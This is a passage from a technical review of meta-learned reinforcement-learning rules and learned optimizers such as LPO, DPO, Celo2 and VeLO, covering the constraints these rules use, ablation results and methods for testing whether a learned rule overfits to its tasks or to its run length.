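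Separation may have reduced performance. Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) write in *Discovered Policy Optimisation* that MetaGenRL fails to improve on DDPG, the hand-designed algorithm it builds on. Separation also doesn't prevent overfitting to the training length. In its basic form, MetaGenRL evaluates an objective by the effect of a single policy update, so it may be prone to short-horizon bias.

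### Ignoring the order of inputs and actions

Suppose an agent has ten sensors and someone plugs them in in a different order. For a network that starts from random weights and learns by gradient descent, this makes no difference on average. Let $x$ be the sensor readings, $W$ the weights of the first layer and $P$ the matrix that reorders the readings. A second network that receives $Px$ and has weights $WP^\top$ computes

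$$WP^\top P x = Wx$$

which is exactly what the first network computes. If $\delta$ is the error signal that reaches the first layer, the first network's gradient is $\delta x^\top$ and the second's is $\delta x^\top P^\top$, which is the same gradient in the new order. The two networks therefore stay matched after every update. Random initialization is as likely to produce $WP^\top$ as $W$, so neither order has an advantage.

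The argument works because one formula updates every weight. By contrast, an RL² network has a separate meta-trained weight for every input, and these weights stay fixed during a task. If the third sensor always showed the distance to the reward during meta-training, the network can store that fact and will then fail when the sensors are reordered.

In *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021) argue that such symmetries help explain why learned objectives generalize better than typical in-context learners. To test this, they built an in-context learner that reuses one learning rule throughout the network and is unaffected by the order of its inputs and outputs. They report that these symmetries can improve generalization to new observations, actions, tasks and environments. This is more direct evidence than MetaGenRL's comparison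 with RL², because the new system has the symmetries but doesn't train its agent by backpropagation on a learned objective.

Shuffling the labels of the training tasks, as in the Omniglot experiments, similarly trains a network not to rely on their order. But ten labels have 3,628,800 possible orders, and the network may learn to handle only those it has seen. A symmetric architecture handles them all without any examples. However, its rule can't use a fixed order when there is one. If all the relevant robots have their joints wired the same way, a symmetric rule still has to relearn the wiring in every run.

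### A penalty that meets two conditions

Learned Policy Optimisation, the rule that Jackson's team extended to make TA-LPO, learns only the penalty for changing an agent's policy. At each round, the new policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big] - D(\pi \mid s)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $D$ is the penalty, called the drift. PPO has a fixed drift function, while the learned one can take any form that meets two conditions from *Mirror Learning* (2022), the theory behind the method:

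1. The drift is never negative, and it is zero when the policy hasn't changed.
2. Its gradient is also zero when the policy hasn't changed.

Keeping the same policy scores zero, because the expected advantage and the drift are both zero, so the best new policy scores at least zero. Since the drift can only lower the score, the new policy's expected advantage must also be at least zero, which means the policy hasn't become worse. The condition on the gradient prevents the drift from trapping the agent at a policy that could still improve. Together, these properties guarantee that the return never falls from one round to the next and converges to the best possible return.

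Lu and colleagues enforce the conditions through the network's inputs and its last layer. The inputs are functions of the advantage and the probability ratio $p$:

$$x = \big[\,1-p,\ (1-p)^2,\ (1-p)A,\ (1-p)^2A,\ \log p,\ (\log p)^2,\ A\log p,\ A(\log p)^2\,\big]$$

These are all zero at $p = 1$, and the network $\tilde f$ has no bias terms, the constants that layers usually add to their outputs, so its output is also zero there. The drift for one action is

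$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\tilde f(x) - \xi + \text{ReLU}\big((p - \text{clip}(p, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon))\,A\big)\Big), \qquad \xi = 10^{-6}$$

The outer ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the drift can't be negative. The inner ReLU is PPO's drift, in which the clip function keeps $p$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. At $p = 1$ this term is zero, and the expression inside the outer ReLU equals $-\xi$. Because that is slightly below zero, the drift stays at zero just to either side of $p = 1$, so its gradient there is also zero. Without $\xi$, the corner of the ReLU would lie exactly at $p = 1$.

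The conditions hold for any weights, even random ones, so meta-training can't break them by overfitting. However, a drift of zero everywhere also satisfies both conditions, and it leaves the policy with no penalty. That algorithm is valid in theory, but Lu and colleagues note that such unconstrained updates are unstable in practice. The guarantee assumes exact advantages and an exact maximum, whereas real agents estimate the advantages from samples and take a few gradient steps. It also concerns the eventual result, while a user cares about the return after a fixed number of updates.

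The experiments suggest that starting near PPO mattered more than the conditions. Lu's team also meta-trained LPO-Zero, a version with the same kind of inputs but no PPO term. It did much worse than the main version, even though it was meta-trained on several simulated robots and the main version only on the four-legged Ant. The team thinks more meta-training might have helped LPO-Zero. The networks and meta-training set-ups also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the PPO term. The main version outperformed PPO on most of the other robots, with settings that were chosen for PPO and varied between robots.

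The learned drift turned out to be more flexible than it needed to be. The network has just over 1,100 weights, and Lu's team replaced it with a formula they wrote by hand after studying its behaviour:

$$f(p, A) = \begin{cases} \text{ReLU}\big((p-1)A - 2\tanh((p-1)A/2)\big) & A \ge 0 \\ \text{ReLU}\big(A\log p - 0.6\tanh(A\log p/0.6)\big) & A < 0 \end{cases}$$

This formula, Discovered Policy Optimisation, performed about as well as the network. Meta-training had therefore found something new that a person could state in two lines. Lu and colleagues warn that the rule may still depend on details of the PPO code it was trained with, a kind of overfitting that their constraints don't prevent. The code's programmers had optimized it for speed rather than for learning from little experience.

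### Stabilizing terms and wider networks

Learned optimizers need different constraints, because their usual failure is a loss that stalls or explodes. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022) add hand-designed terms that stabilize the learned update. For example, suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$ and the learned part of the update moves $\theta$ by $-m$ times the gradient, so each step multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - mh$. If the network outputs a small $m$ with the wrong sign in an unfamiliar situation, so that $mh = -0.1$, the parameter grows by 10% per step. Adding an ordinary gradient step with $\eta h = 0.5$ changes the multiplier from 1.1 to 0.6, so the parameter shrinks.

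This protection fails if $mh$ falls below $-0.5$, because the learned part then outweighs the hand-designed one and the parameter grows again. A designer therefore also has to restrict the size of the learned part, which limits how much it can improve on the hand-designed step.

μLO, by Thérien and colleagues (2024), addresses the width of the learner. A unit in a network adds up the products of its weights and inputs. If it has $n$ inputs of size 1, and an update moves every weight by $u$ in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by $nu$. With $u = 0.001$, the change is 0.1 in a layer of width 100 and 10 in a layer of width 10,000. An optimizer that learned its step sizes on narrow networks will therefore overshoot on wide ones. Scaling the updates by $1/n$ makes the change the same at both widths. Such scaling removes one difference between small training tasks and large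 real ones, but it doesn't tell the optimizer anything about new kinds of data.

Results from Celo2 suggest that the width problem is real. Moudgil and colleagues tuned Celo2's learning rate separately for three language models, and the best rate fell as width increased, from 0.000464 at width 384 to about 0.0002 at width 768 and 0.00002 at width 2,048. The models also differed in depth and amount of training data, so width may not explain the whole fall.

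### Celo2 and the size of its updates

Celo2 uses a small network, with two hidden layers of eight units, to propose a change for every parameter. It then processes the proposals for each weight matrix in two steps.

The first step makes the update approximately orthonormal. An update matrix usually changes the layer strongly in a few directions and weakly in others, and its singular values measure these strengths. Celo2 divides the matrix by its overall size and then repeats the following calculation five times:

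$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^\top)X + 2.0315\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

This brings all the singular values close together. For example, if one starts at ten times another, they end at about 0.70 and 0.71. The hand-designed optimizer Muon applies the same procedure to its momentum.

The second step fixes the size of the update by dividing it by its root mean square:

$$\Delta \leftarrow \frac{\Delta}{\text{RMS}(\Delta)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\Delta - \eta\,\alpha\,\theta$$

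Here $\eta$ is the learning rate the user chooses and $\alpha$ is the weight decay. If the network's outputs are 1,000 times too large, the division cancels the error. The network can't store a step size or make the updates explode, however long the run lasts, but it can still output a bad direction.

Moudgil and colleagues credit normalization for Celo2's stability. In their ablations, they trained a 30-million-parameter language model with Celo2-base, which omits the orthonormal step.

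| Version of Celo2-base | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 3.812 |
| No normalization of the updates | 3.961 |
| Normalization added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| Extra output that scales each parameter's step | 3.900 |
| 4 units per hidden layer instead of 8 | 4.128 |
| 32 units per hidden layer | 3.869 |
| No random rescaling of the training tasks | 4.417 |

Normalization helps only when the network was trained with it. The extra output makes the optimizer more expressive but worsens its results, which fits the idea that letting the rule control step sizes is harmful. Averaging the step-size factor over each weight matrix, as Harrison's team did, raised the loss further, to 4.075. An intermediate network size works best, since four units are too few and 32 are slightly too many. Rescaling the tasks has the largest effect in the table, although it does not change the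 form of the rule.

These ablations don't explain Celo2's success in long runs, because each ablation run lasted only about 4,600 steps (calculated from the amount of data and the batch size), a little over twice the longest practice run. In the ImageNet run, which was 25 times as long as the longest practice run, Celo2 beat both VeLO and a tuned AdamW. But the paper doesn't repeat that run without normalization, so the claim that normalization keeps long runs stable is based on how normalization works, not on a direct test.

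Orthonormal updates lowered the loss on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, even when the team added them after meta-training, but including them in meta-training helped more. Using AdamW for biases and other one-dimensional parameters also improved the results. Both changes replace learned behaviour with hand-designed behaviour.

A comparison with Muon on GPT-2 measures how much the learned part contributes. Standard Celo2 ended with a loss of 3.368, slightly worse than tuned Muon's 3.356. The team then multiplied Celo2's updates by 0.2, as its version of Muon does, so that the only remaining difference was that Celo2 orthonormalized the network's proposal and Muon orthonormalized momentum. With this change, Celo2 had a lower loss than Muon for most of the run but finished only 0.0005 ahead, so the learned network gave almost no advantage over plain momentum by the end.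 On the 1.3-billion-parameter model that Huang's team tested, Muon beat Celo2 even when Celo2 used ELO's improved meta-training.

### Recombining past gradients

Celo2 controls the size of an update but lets its network propose any direction. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, published in October 2026 by Choi, Maulana and Jung of the Korean university KAIST, restricts the direction too. Their optimizer stores averages of past gradients, and every update is a weighted sum of these averages:

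$$\Delta\theta = -\sum_h \alpha_h S_h, \qquad \alpha_h = s\,a_h, \quad a_h \ge 0, \quad \sum_h a_h = 1$$

With all six slots full, $S_1$ holds the latest gradient, and the later slots average up to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 earlier ones, for a total of 63 steps. A network with 37,389 parameters sets the weights $a_h$ and the gain $s$ for each group of up to 256 parameters. It can vary how much recent and older gradients count, but it can only produce directions that are positive mixtures of them.

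The gain is tightly limited as well:

$$s = 2\,\sigma\big(z_0 + 0.5\tanh(q)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The number $z_0$ is fixed once meta-training ends, and $q$ depends on the current state of the run. Since the tanh term stays between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the largest possible gain is always less than 2.72 times the smallest. The optimizer therefore can't use its gain to learn a schedule that cuts the step size a hundredfold just before its practice runs end. This may help to explain why it works in much longer runs, although the paper doesn't test the limit on the gain.

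The team meta-trained the optimizer on four networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters each, in runs of 160 steps with a truncation window of 20. This took 0.87 GPU-hours. They then trained BERT-Tiny, a small language model, for 100,000 steps, 625 times the length of a meta-training run. For the long runs, they added slots that held averages over increasingly long periods, so the history covered the whole run.

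| Parameters that the learned optimizer updates | BERT-Tiny loss | GPT-Tiny loss |
|---|---|---|
| All except the embeddings and output layer | 3.463 | 4.250 |
| All | 3.889 | 4.299 |
| None (Adam updates everything) | about 3.81 | 4.268 |

GPT-Tiny, another small language model, was trained for 50,000 steps. The best results came from using Adam for the output layer and the embeddings (the numbers that represent each word or word fragment) and the learned optimizer for the rest. When the learned optimizer updated everything, it did worse than Adam on both models. It remained stable, though, so the constraint did prevent the long-run failures that earlier optimizers suffered.

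Adam was also a weak baseline. Choi's team ran it with a default learning rate of 0.001 and didn't tune it for any task, because they wanted to compare optimizers that people can use without adjustment. Tuning Adam might well close the 0.018 gap on GPT-Tiny, but the experiments don't show whether it would close the larger gap on BERT-Tiny. On an image task, momentum with default settings reached 32.5% accuracy and the learned optimizer reached 31.1% when the team selected the version with the lowest validation loss. Momentum also did better in two of nine comparisons on networks that classify graph nodes.

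The paper credits the optimizer's recombination of past gradients, but its ablations test only details of that design. Limiting the history to 63 steps raised BERT-Tiny's loss from 3.463 to 3.824, which erased the advantage over Adam. The longer history matters on that task, even though meta-training never used it. On GPT-Tiny, the loss rose only to 4.261. Changing how the optimizer groups parameters had no consistent effect. Testing the restriction to past gradients itself would require meta-training a similar network that can output any direction and running it for 100,000 steps.

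The long history also takes memory. The optimizer's state for BERT-Tiny occupies 301 megabytes, compared with 35 for Adam. Each training step takes 13.5% longer than with Adam on BERT-Tiny and more than twice as long on GPT-Tiny.

### Networks, formulas and code from a language model

A formula is another way to limit a rule. Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of finding rules for reinforcement learning, some of which produce neural networks and others formulas or short programs:

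- Black-box learning meta-trains a neural network directly.
- Black-box distillation trains a second network to reproduce the first one's outputs. The second network is either the same size or has layers half as wide.
- Symbolic distillation searches for a formula that reproduces the network's outputs.
- In language-model proposal, the model o3-mini writes a rule as code, sees how well it trains agents and proposes another. It starts from a hand-designed algorithm.

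They left out direct symbolic search, which tests candidate formulas on the task itself. An earlier search for a supervised-learning optimizer had to evaluate 30,000 candidates, and each evaluation takes much more computation in reinforcement learning.

The team meta-trained most rules twice, once on Ant and once on the Min-Atar games, and tested them on ten environments. For Learned Policy Optimisation, the language model's proposals did worst on the training environments and best on the others. The researchers found this unsurprising because the proposals closely resembled PPO, which was designed to work across many environments. For instance, the proposal from the Ant experiment does not penalise small changes in an action's probability, but applies a growing penalty to changes beyond PPO's usual limit.

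This pattern didn't hold for every kind of rule.

| Rule | Number of inputs | Result of the language model's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Learned Policy Optimisation | 7 | Worst on training environments, best on others |
| "No Features", a simple learned optimizer | 8 | Best on both |
| OPEN, a learned optimizer without memory | 20 | Failed on both |
| OPEN with memory | 20 | Better than black-box learning on new environments |
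| Learned Policy Gradient | 19 | Not tested |

OPEN is an optimizer that also receives inputs such as the stage of training and how inactive each neuron is. The language model couldn't combine so many inputs into a working rule. For the version of OPEN with memory, the language model's best proposal was an early one that stayed very close to Adam. The black-box version of that optimizer performed well on its training games but overfitted to them. For Learned Policy Gradient, the team had no suitable hand-designed algorithm for the language model to start from.

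The comparison of optimizers also favours the language model on new environments. Its code takes a learning rate as an input, which the researchers had tuned for SGD or Adam in each environment, including the test environments. The black-box optimizers were not given a tuned learning rate. Some of the apparent generalization may therefore come from tuning on the test environments. This matters less for Learned Policy Optimisation, because every version used a tuned learning rate. Only the language model's proposals were also given PPO's clipping limit, but it was 0.2 in every environment.

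Symbolic distillation gave little support to the idea that formulas generalize better because they are simple. It worked about as well as the other forms of distillation for Learned Policy Optimisation but failed for OPEN. One of the simple formulas for OPEN lost the information that an optimizer needs, because it changes every parameter by $-0.00041$ plus a little random noise, whatever the direction of the gradient.

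Halving the width of the network improved average results for Learned Policy Gradient, which has about 200,000 parameters, but sometimes harmed OPEN, which has about 1,000. Distilling the network into a second one of the same size was safer and often slightly improved results on new environments. Distillation needs no further experience, because the second network learns from artificial inputs.

Distillation failed for OPEN with memory, apparently because the training runs are so long. Goldie and colleagues trained the second network on sequences of 20 or 100 steps, but OPEN keeps its memory for a whole run, which can last tens of thousands of steps. They conclude that copying a rule over such long runs is too hard. They recommend a language model when the rule has few inputs, there is a good algorithm to start from, and settings can be tuned in the new environment. When the rule has many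 inputs, they recommend black-box learning. They meta-trained each rule with only one random seed, so some of the differences between methods may be due to chance.

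## Testing a learned rule for overfitting

A single benchmark score can't show whether a learned rule has overfitted to its tasks or to its horizon, because most benchmarks change both at once. Four tests, done in order, separate the causes:

1. Run the rule on new tasks from the training distribution, at the training horizon.
2. Keep the horizon and switch to other kinds of task.
3. Go back to the familiar kind of task and vary the horizon, using rules meta-trained at several horizons.
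4. Change the tasks and the horizon together.

### New tasks from the training distribution

Testing a learned optimizer on classes it did not see in meta-training detects memorization. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* split the ImageNet classes into 700 for meta-training and 300 for testing. Each task was to train a small convolutional network on ten classes from one of the two groups. The optimizer could learn how such networks train, but storing weights for particular classes would not help it on the test tasks. It did nearly as well on the test tasks as on the training tasks. The researchers expected this because the optimizer had only about 1,000 parameters and processed each of the learner's weights separately.

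In-context learners have more opportunity to memorize. Alver and Precup (2020), in *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, tested RL² on two Procgen games. In one, the agent looks for a coin at the far left or far right of a level. In the other, it collects keys and unlocks doors to reach a gem. The agent sees only a small area around itself and plays each level twice, so it should explore in the first episode and go straight to the target in the second. Agents meta-trained on 100,000 levels behaved this way on levels they had not seen.

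Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. It took about 10,000 training levels to close the gap. The gap was still large at the numbers Procgen's designers recommend for training, which are 200 levels in easy mode and 500 in regular mode. Alver and Precup ran each experiment three times. RL² was the only meta-learning method they managed to train on these games, so the result may not hold for other methods.

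The gap between training and test scores can be misleading on its own. It was smaller in the gem game, but only because the agents also scored poorly on their training levels. A test should therefore report both scores as well as the gap.

Readers also need to check what a paper means by "in-distribution". Goldie and colleagues use it for an algorithm's return on the meta-training tasks themselves. Researchers can use that score to tell whether meta-training worked, but not whether the algorithm memorized those tasks.

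### Other kinds of task

How well a learned rule generalizes depends on how much the new tasks differ from its training tasks, so it helps to test the rule on increasingly different tasks. *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) does this for a model that learns to choose training settings by imitating existing search methods. The first test uses new tasks with the same settings to choose from. The second uses unfamiliar settings, including those of CatBoost (a program that builds decision trees), and four mathematical functions to optimize. The paper reports that in both tests the model performs about as well as the methods it imitates.

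Goldie's task generator, described in *DiscoGen* (2026), comes with fixed lists of training and test tasks for such tests. For one group of reinforcement-learning problems, meta-training uses the MinAtar games Breakout and Freeway, and testing uses Asterix and Space Invaders. In another group, some test tasks are larger versions of training tasks, such as a 4-by-4 puzzle in place of a 3-by-3 one, while others are new, such as a simulated ant that plays football. Averaging results across all the test tasks in that group would combine performance on larger versions of training tasks with performance on new kinds of task.

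Alver and Precup changed only the difficulty of the levels. Agents trained on easy levels could handle a mixture of difficulties in the gem game but not in the coin game. The researchers think this is because an agent can wander safely in the gem game, while random exploration in the coin game can kill it before it learns anything useful for the second episode. Agents trained only on hard levels sometimes failed to learn at all.

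Running a hand-designed optimizer on the new tasks shows whether they are simply harder. When Lv and colleagues replaced the digit network's sigmoid units with tanh, another smooth function, the loss of Andrychowicz's learned optimizer rose from 0.24 to 0.50, while Adam's stayed at 0.31. The new task was no harder for Adam, so the learned optimizer must have depended on something specific to the sigmoid network.

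A learned rule can do well on familiar kinds of task and still fail on others. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods that meta-train on recorded experience. It reports that CORRO, an earlier method, did adequately on familiar kinds of task but much worse on others. The paper proposes a competing method, so its researchers benefit from tests that CORRO fails.

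### A grid of training and test horizons

A rule may do badly in long runs because it has specialized to short ones, or because no rule of its design can handle long runs. A second rule, meta-trained on long runs, helps to distinguish these explanations. The table gives invented scores for two rules of the same design, meta-trained on the same task distribution. As in the tests of Celo, each score is the final loss of a hand-designed optimizer, tuned for each task and run length, divided by the learned rule's final loss.

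| Test tasks | Length of practice runs | Tested at 1,000 steps | Tested at 10,000 steps | Tested at 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, from the training distribution | 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| New, from the training distribution | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| Another kind | 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Another kind | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

On familiar tasks, the short-run rule's score falls from 1.10 to 0.60 when the run grows from 1,000 to 10,000 steps. The long-run rule scores 1.08 at 10,000 steps, so this design can handle the longer run and the short-run rule has overfitted to its training length. The long-run rule scores only 1.00 at 1,000 steps, which is some evidence of a trade-off. A score of 1.10 there would have shown that the short-run rule's failure was avoidable.

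The long-run rule instead does worse when the kind of task changes, scoring 20 to 22% lower at every run length. Because the drop is nearly the same at every length, meta-training on longer runs probably wouldn't fix it. Meta-training a third rule on the other kind of task would show whether this design can do better there at all.

For the short-run rule, changing the tasks and the run length together lowers the score more than the separate tests would suggest. The new tasks multiply its score by 0.80, and the longer run multiplies it by 0.545. If these effects were independent, its score would be $1.10 \times 0.80 \times 0.545 = 0.48$. The actual score is 0.36, so this rule handles long runs even worse on unfamiliar tasks.

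The score doesn't show what went wrong during the run. Suppose the tuned optimizer reaches losses of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10 at the three lengths. The short-run rule's scores on familiar tasks then correspond to a loss of 0.50 at all three, so it stopped improving by step 1,000 but never made the learner worse. A rule whose loss fell to 0.20 and then rose back to 0.50 could have the same score at 10,000 steps, so the test should keep the full loss curves.

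A learned optimizer can work at twice its training length and still fail on longer runs. Andrychowicz's optimizer, trained on runs of 100 steps, still worked at 200, but Lv and colleagues found that its loss rose sharply after about 400. At 100 steps, it had a lower loss than RNNprop and the hand-designed optimizers, and Lv and colleagues suspect that this lead was itself a result of overfitting.

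*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* describes an optimizer that held steady for much longer. The researchers meta-trained a version for networks with batch normalization, a standard way of rescaling a network's activations, on runs of up to about 10,000 steps. They then ran it for 100,000 steps on several new tasks. The training and test losses both stayed level, but unlike hand-designed optimizers, it never fully minimized the training loss. The researchers credit this for the steady test loss. Meta-training had rewarded low loss on validation data, not a complete fit to the training data. The optimizer therefore suits users who care about performance on new data, but not those who need the lowest possible training loss.

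Tests should also include runs shorter than those in meta-training, since Lange and Sprekeler's agents lost reward when runs were either shorter or longer than in training. A rule that receives the run length, as TA-LPG does, needs a separate run for each length tested, as does a rule with a preset learning-rate schedule.

### Choices that change the verdict

The baseline needs retuning for each horizon, because the best learning rate for 100 steps may be poor for 10,000. Lv's team retuned its baselines and found that Adam could beat RNNprop at 10,000 steps only with a learning rate between 0.004 and 0.01. A comparison using a rate outside that range would have made RNNprop seem to generalize better than it did.

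The result also depends on how many of the baseline's settings are tuned. The ImageNet researchers meta-trained the version for networks with batch normalization five times. Four runs produced an optimizer that beat Adam with a tuned learning rate, but none beat Adam with eight tuned settings, including the learning-rate schedule and the regularization. For Celo, Moudgil and colleagues allowed the hand-designed optimizers between ten and more than a thousand trials per task and kept the best. That is a demanding comparison for an optimizer meant to spare users the tuning. Default settings would be a fairer baseline for testing whether a rule saves effort, but not whether it gives the best results.

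Final loss and average loss can favour different rules. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, meta-trained an optimizer for linear regression to minimise the average loss over a run. It beat tuned momentum on that measure because it reduced the loss faster early on, but momentum kept reducing the loss late in the run. A test that uses only the meta-training objective can miss a weakness that the objective created. For the same reason, the ImageNet researchers checked both training and test loss. An optimizer they meta-trained to lower the training loss did so quickly, but its test loss was poor.

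Comparing learning rules by step count favours those that need more computation per step. On a graphics processor, the ImageNet optimizer completed 177 batches per second and Adam 278, so the ImageNet optimizer saved time only if it reached the same loss in fewer than 64% as many steps. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, the learned optimizer had a lower training loss than Adam after the same number of arithmetic operations on Cora, a dataset of linked research papers.

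Results from several tasks need a common scale, or the task with the largest losses will dominate the average. Dividing by a tuned baseline, as in the invented table, is one way to do this, but the choice of average also matters. Suppose a rule scores 1.2 on three tasks and diverges on a fourth, where it scores 0.01. The mean is 0.90. The mean of the middle half of the scores, which Goldie's and Moudgil's teams use, is 1.2, which hides the failure. That average is useful for comparing typical performance, but a test for overfitting should also report how often the rule failed.

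Rare failures occur in practice. Sucker, Fadili and Ochs (2024) found in *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* that their optimizer's mean loss on quadratic problems was far from its median because it became unstable on a few of them. Lv's team removed runs with extremely large losses before plotting its curves. None of these runs came from RNNprop, so the plots make the other optimizers look more reliable than they were.

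Separate meta-training runs can also produce different rules, as Lange and Sprekeler's 1,000 networks did near the border between exploring and not exploring. Goldie's team describes its single meta-training run per rule as standard practice, because of the cost. Its confidence intervals come from 16 test seeds, so they cover the variation between test runs but not between rules. If $M$ meta-training runs each get $n$ test runs, the standard error of the average score is

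$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{rule}}^2}{M} + \frac{s_{\text{test}}^2}{Mn}}$$

where $s_{\text{rule}}$ is the standard deviation between rules and $s_{\text{test}}$ the standard deviation between test runs of one rule. Suppose both are 0.1. With one rule and 16 test runs, the standard error is 0.103, but an estimate from the test runs alone would put it at 0.025. Four rules with four test runs each would reduce the true figure to 0.056. The number of test runs is the same, though the extra meta-training may be expensive.

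Finally, a team should not use the test tasks to choose the rule. Suppose it compares 20 versions that all have a true score of 1.00, and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best-looking version will score about 1.09 on average, by luck. Using the test tasks to choose when to stop meta-training, or which learning rate to give the rule, has the same effect. A published list of test tasks also produces inflated scores once researchers start designing rules to do well on it. Similarly, a team that picks the version with the best result at 10,000 steps needs a different training length for its final test.

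### Tests outside the original papers

Developers choose their own test tasks and baselines, so independent evaluations are stronger evidence. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested VeLO on a suite of optimizer benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. VeLO's developers had presented it as an optimizer that needs no tuning and outperforms standard ones such as Adam. The paper found that VeLO has a critical setting that needs tuning for each problem, doesn't necessarily find better solutions than its competitors, and doesn't reduce the training loss faster.

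VeLO was not reliably better than existing optimizers in these results, even after meta-training on thousands of tasks. The results don't show why, since the benchmark's tasks may differ from the meta-training tasks in several ways at once. VeLO's own long-run tests had already shown a horizon problem. Measuring how much of the remaining shortfall comes from the tasks would require a grid like the one above.

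Fully independent tests from 2025 and 2026 are harder to find. Goldie and colleagues' comparison includes Learned Policy Gradient and Learned Policy Optimisation, which other teams invented, but it also includes OPEN, which comes from an earlier paper by Goldie. Huang's team tested Celo2, but did so to show that ELO improves it.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tests Disco103 and OPEN on tasks in which several agents must cooperate. Agents that train together can develop habits that work only with each other, so the researchers paired the trained agents with ten new partners. In one coordination task, agents trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, lost 9.8 points with the new partners and ended with a return of 3.0. Agents trained with Disco103 had a return of 10.0. After adjusting for a baseline, the researchers estimated Disco103's advantage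 at 6.4 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 9.5).

This is encouraging for Disco103, which originated in what the paper's title calls "single-agent self-discovery". But the new partners test whether the agents overfitted to their teammates, not whether the learned rule overfitted to its meta-training tasks. How the agents trained also affected the results. With OPEN in a navigation task, decoupling an agent from its partners during training raised its completion rate with a bank of other partners from 71.8% to 82.7%. The researchers measured this after 131,080 steps, so it doesn't show how OPEN behaves in longer runs.

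### Looking for a built-in schedule

Inspecting a rule can help to explain a failure that the grid has found. Maheswaranathan's team studied recurrent optimizers whose only input was the gradient. At step $k$, such an optimizer updates its memory $h$ and then changes one of the learner's parameters:

$$h_{k+1} = F(h_k, g_k), \qquad \Delta\theta_k = w^\top h_{k+1}$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient, and $F$ and $w$ are fixed after meta-training. The effective learning rate is how strongly the update responds to a small change in the gradient:

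$$\eta_k = -\left.\frac{\partial \Delta\theta_k}{\partial g_k}\right|_{g_k = 0}$$

For gradient descent, this is the learning rate. To test for a built-in schedule, the team started the optimizer in its usual initial state, gave it a gradient of zero at every step, and calculated $\eta_k$ as its memory changed. A zero gradient contains no information about the learner's progress, so any change in $\eta_k$ must come from the optimizer itself.

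The researchers meta-trained one optimizer on each of four tasks. The optimizers for linear regression and MNIST had clear schedules, in which the effective learning rate rose and then fell. They had no clock input, but their memory changed in the same way in every run and so served as a clock. The optimizers for the other two tasks, a small classification problem and a function with a curved valley, had no clear schedule.

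Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't report whether the schedules matched the length of the practice runs. Someone could check this by meta-training two copies of an optimizer, one on runs of 1,000 steps and the other on runs of 10,000, and repeating the zero-gradient test on both. If the learning rate falls near step 1,000 in the first and near step 10,000 in the second, the schedule depends on run length. If it falls at the same step in both, the task is a more likely explanation.

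With no gradient, the optimizer's memory settles towards a fixed point. If the distance to that point shrinks by 1% per step, 37% of it remains after 100 steps and only 0.004% after 1,000. By then the built-in schedule should be over, with the learning rate staying at its final value. If that rate is very small, the learner will barely improve for the rest of a long run, and if it is too large, noise will prevent the loss from falling further.

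A direct way to test whether the horizon caused a failure is to change the schedule and see whether the long run improves, since the schedule alone doesn't prove the cause. This test is easier with Celo, because its scheduler is a separate network. Moudgil's team plotted the schedules that Celo chose for new tasks and also tested the update network without the scheduler. They concluded that a robust update rule mattered more for generalization than a robust scheduler.

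The zero-gradient test also misses changes that depend on the gradients. All four of Maheswaranathan's optimizers could adjust their effective learning rate in response to gradient size, so recording $\eta_k$ during real runs is also useful. Inspecting an optimizer can also show that it has specialized to its training tasks. One early version of the linear-regression optimizer had learned ordinary momentum, with settings that matched the best ones for its distribution of regression problems. An optimizer tuned this closely may do worse on problems with a different range of curvatures.

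### What a PAC-Bayesian guarantee covers

The tests so far measure performance on a sample of tasks. A PAC-Bayesian guarantee gives an upper limit on the average loss over the whole distribution the sample came from. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayesian" refers to using a probability distribution over rules instead of a single rule.

Sucker, Fadili and Ochs prove such guarantees for learned optimizers. A simple case, which they derive from their general theorem, applies when the loss always lies between 0 and $C$. Let $R(\phi)$ be the rule's expected final loss on a new task, and $\hat R(\phi)$ its average final loss on $m$ sampled tasks. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over the choice of those tasks, every distribution $Q$ over the meta-parameters satisfies

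$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim Q}[R(\phi)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim Q}[\hat R(\phi)] + \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda C^2}{8m}$$

$P$ is a distribution over the meta-parameters, and $\lambda$ is a positive number. The researchers choose both before looking at the $m$ tasks. The KL term grows as meta-training moves $Q$ away from $P$. A rule with a low average loss on the sampled tasks will usually have a larger KL term.

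Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, $m$ is 1,000, the KL divergence is 5, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 250. The two extra terms then add up to 0.063. If the average loss on the sampled tasks is 0.20, the guarantee limits the expected loss on new tasks to 0.263. With 10,000 tasks and $\lambda = 800$, the extra terms add up to 0.020.

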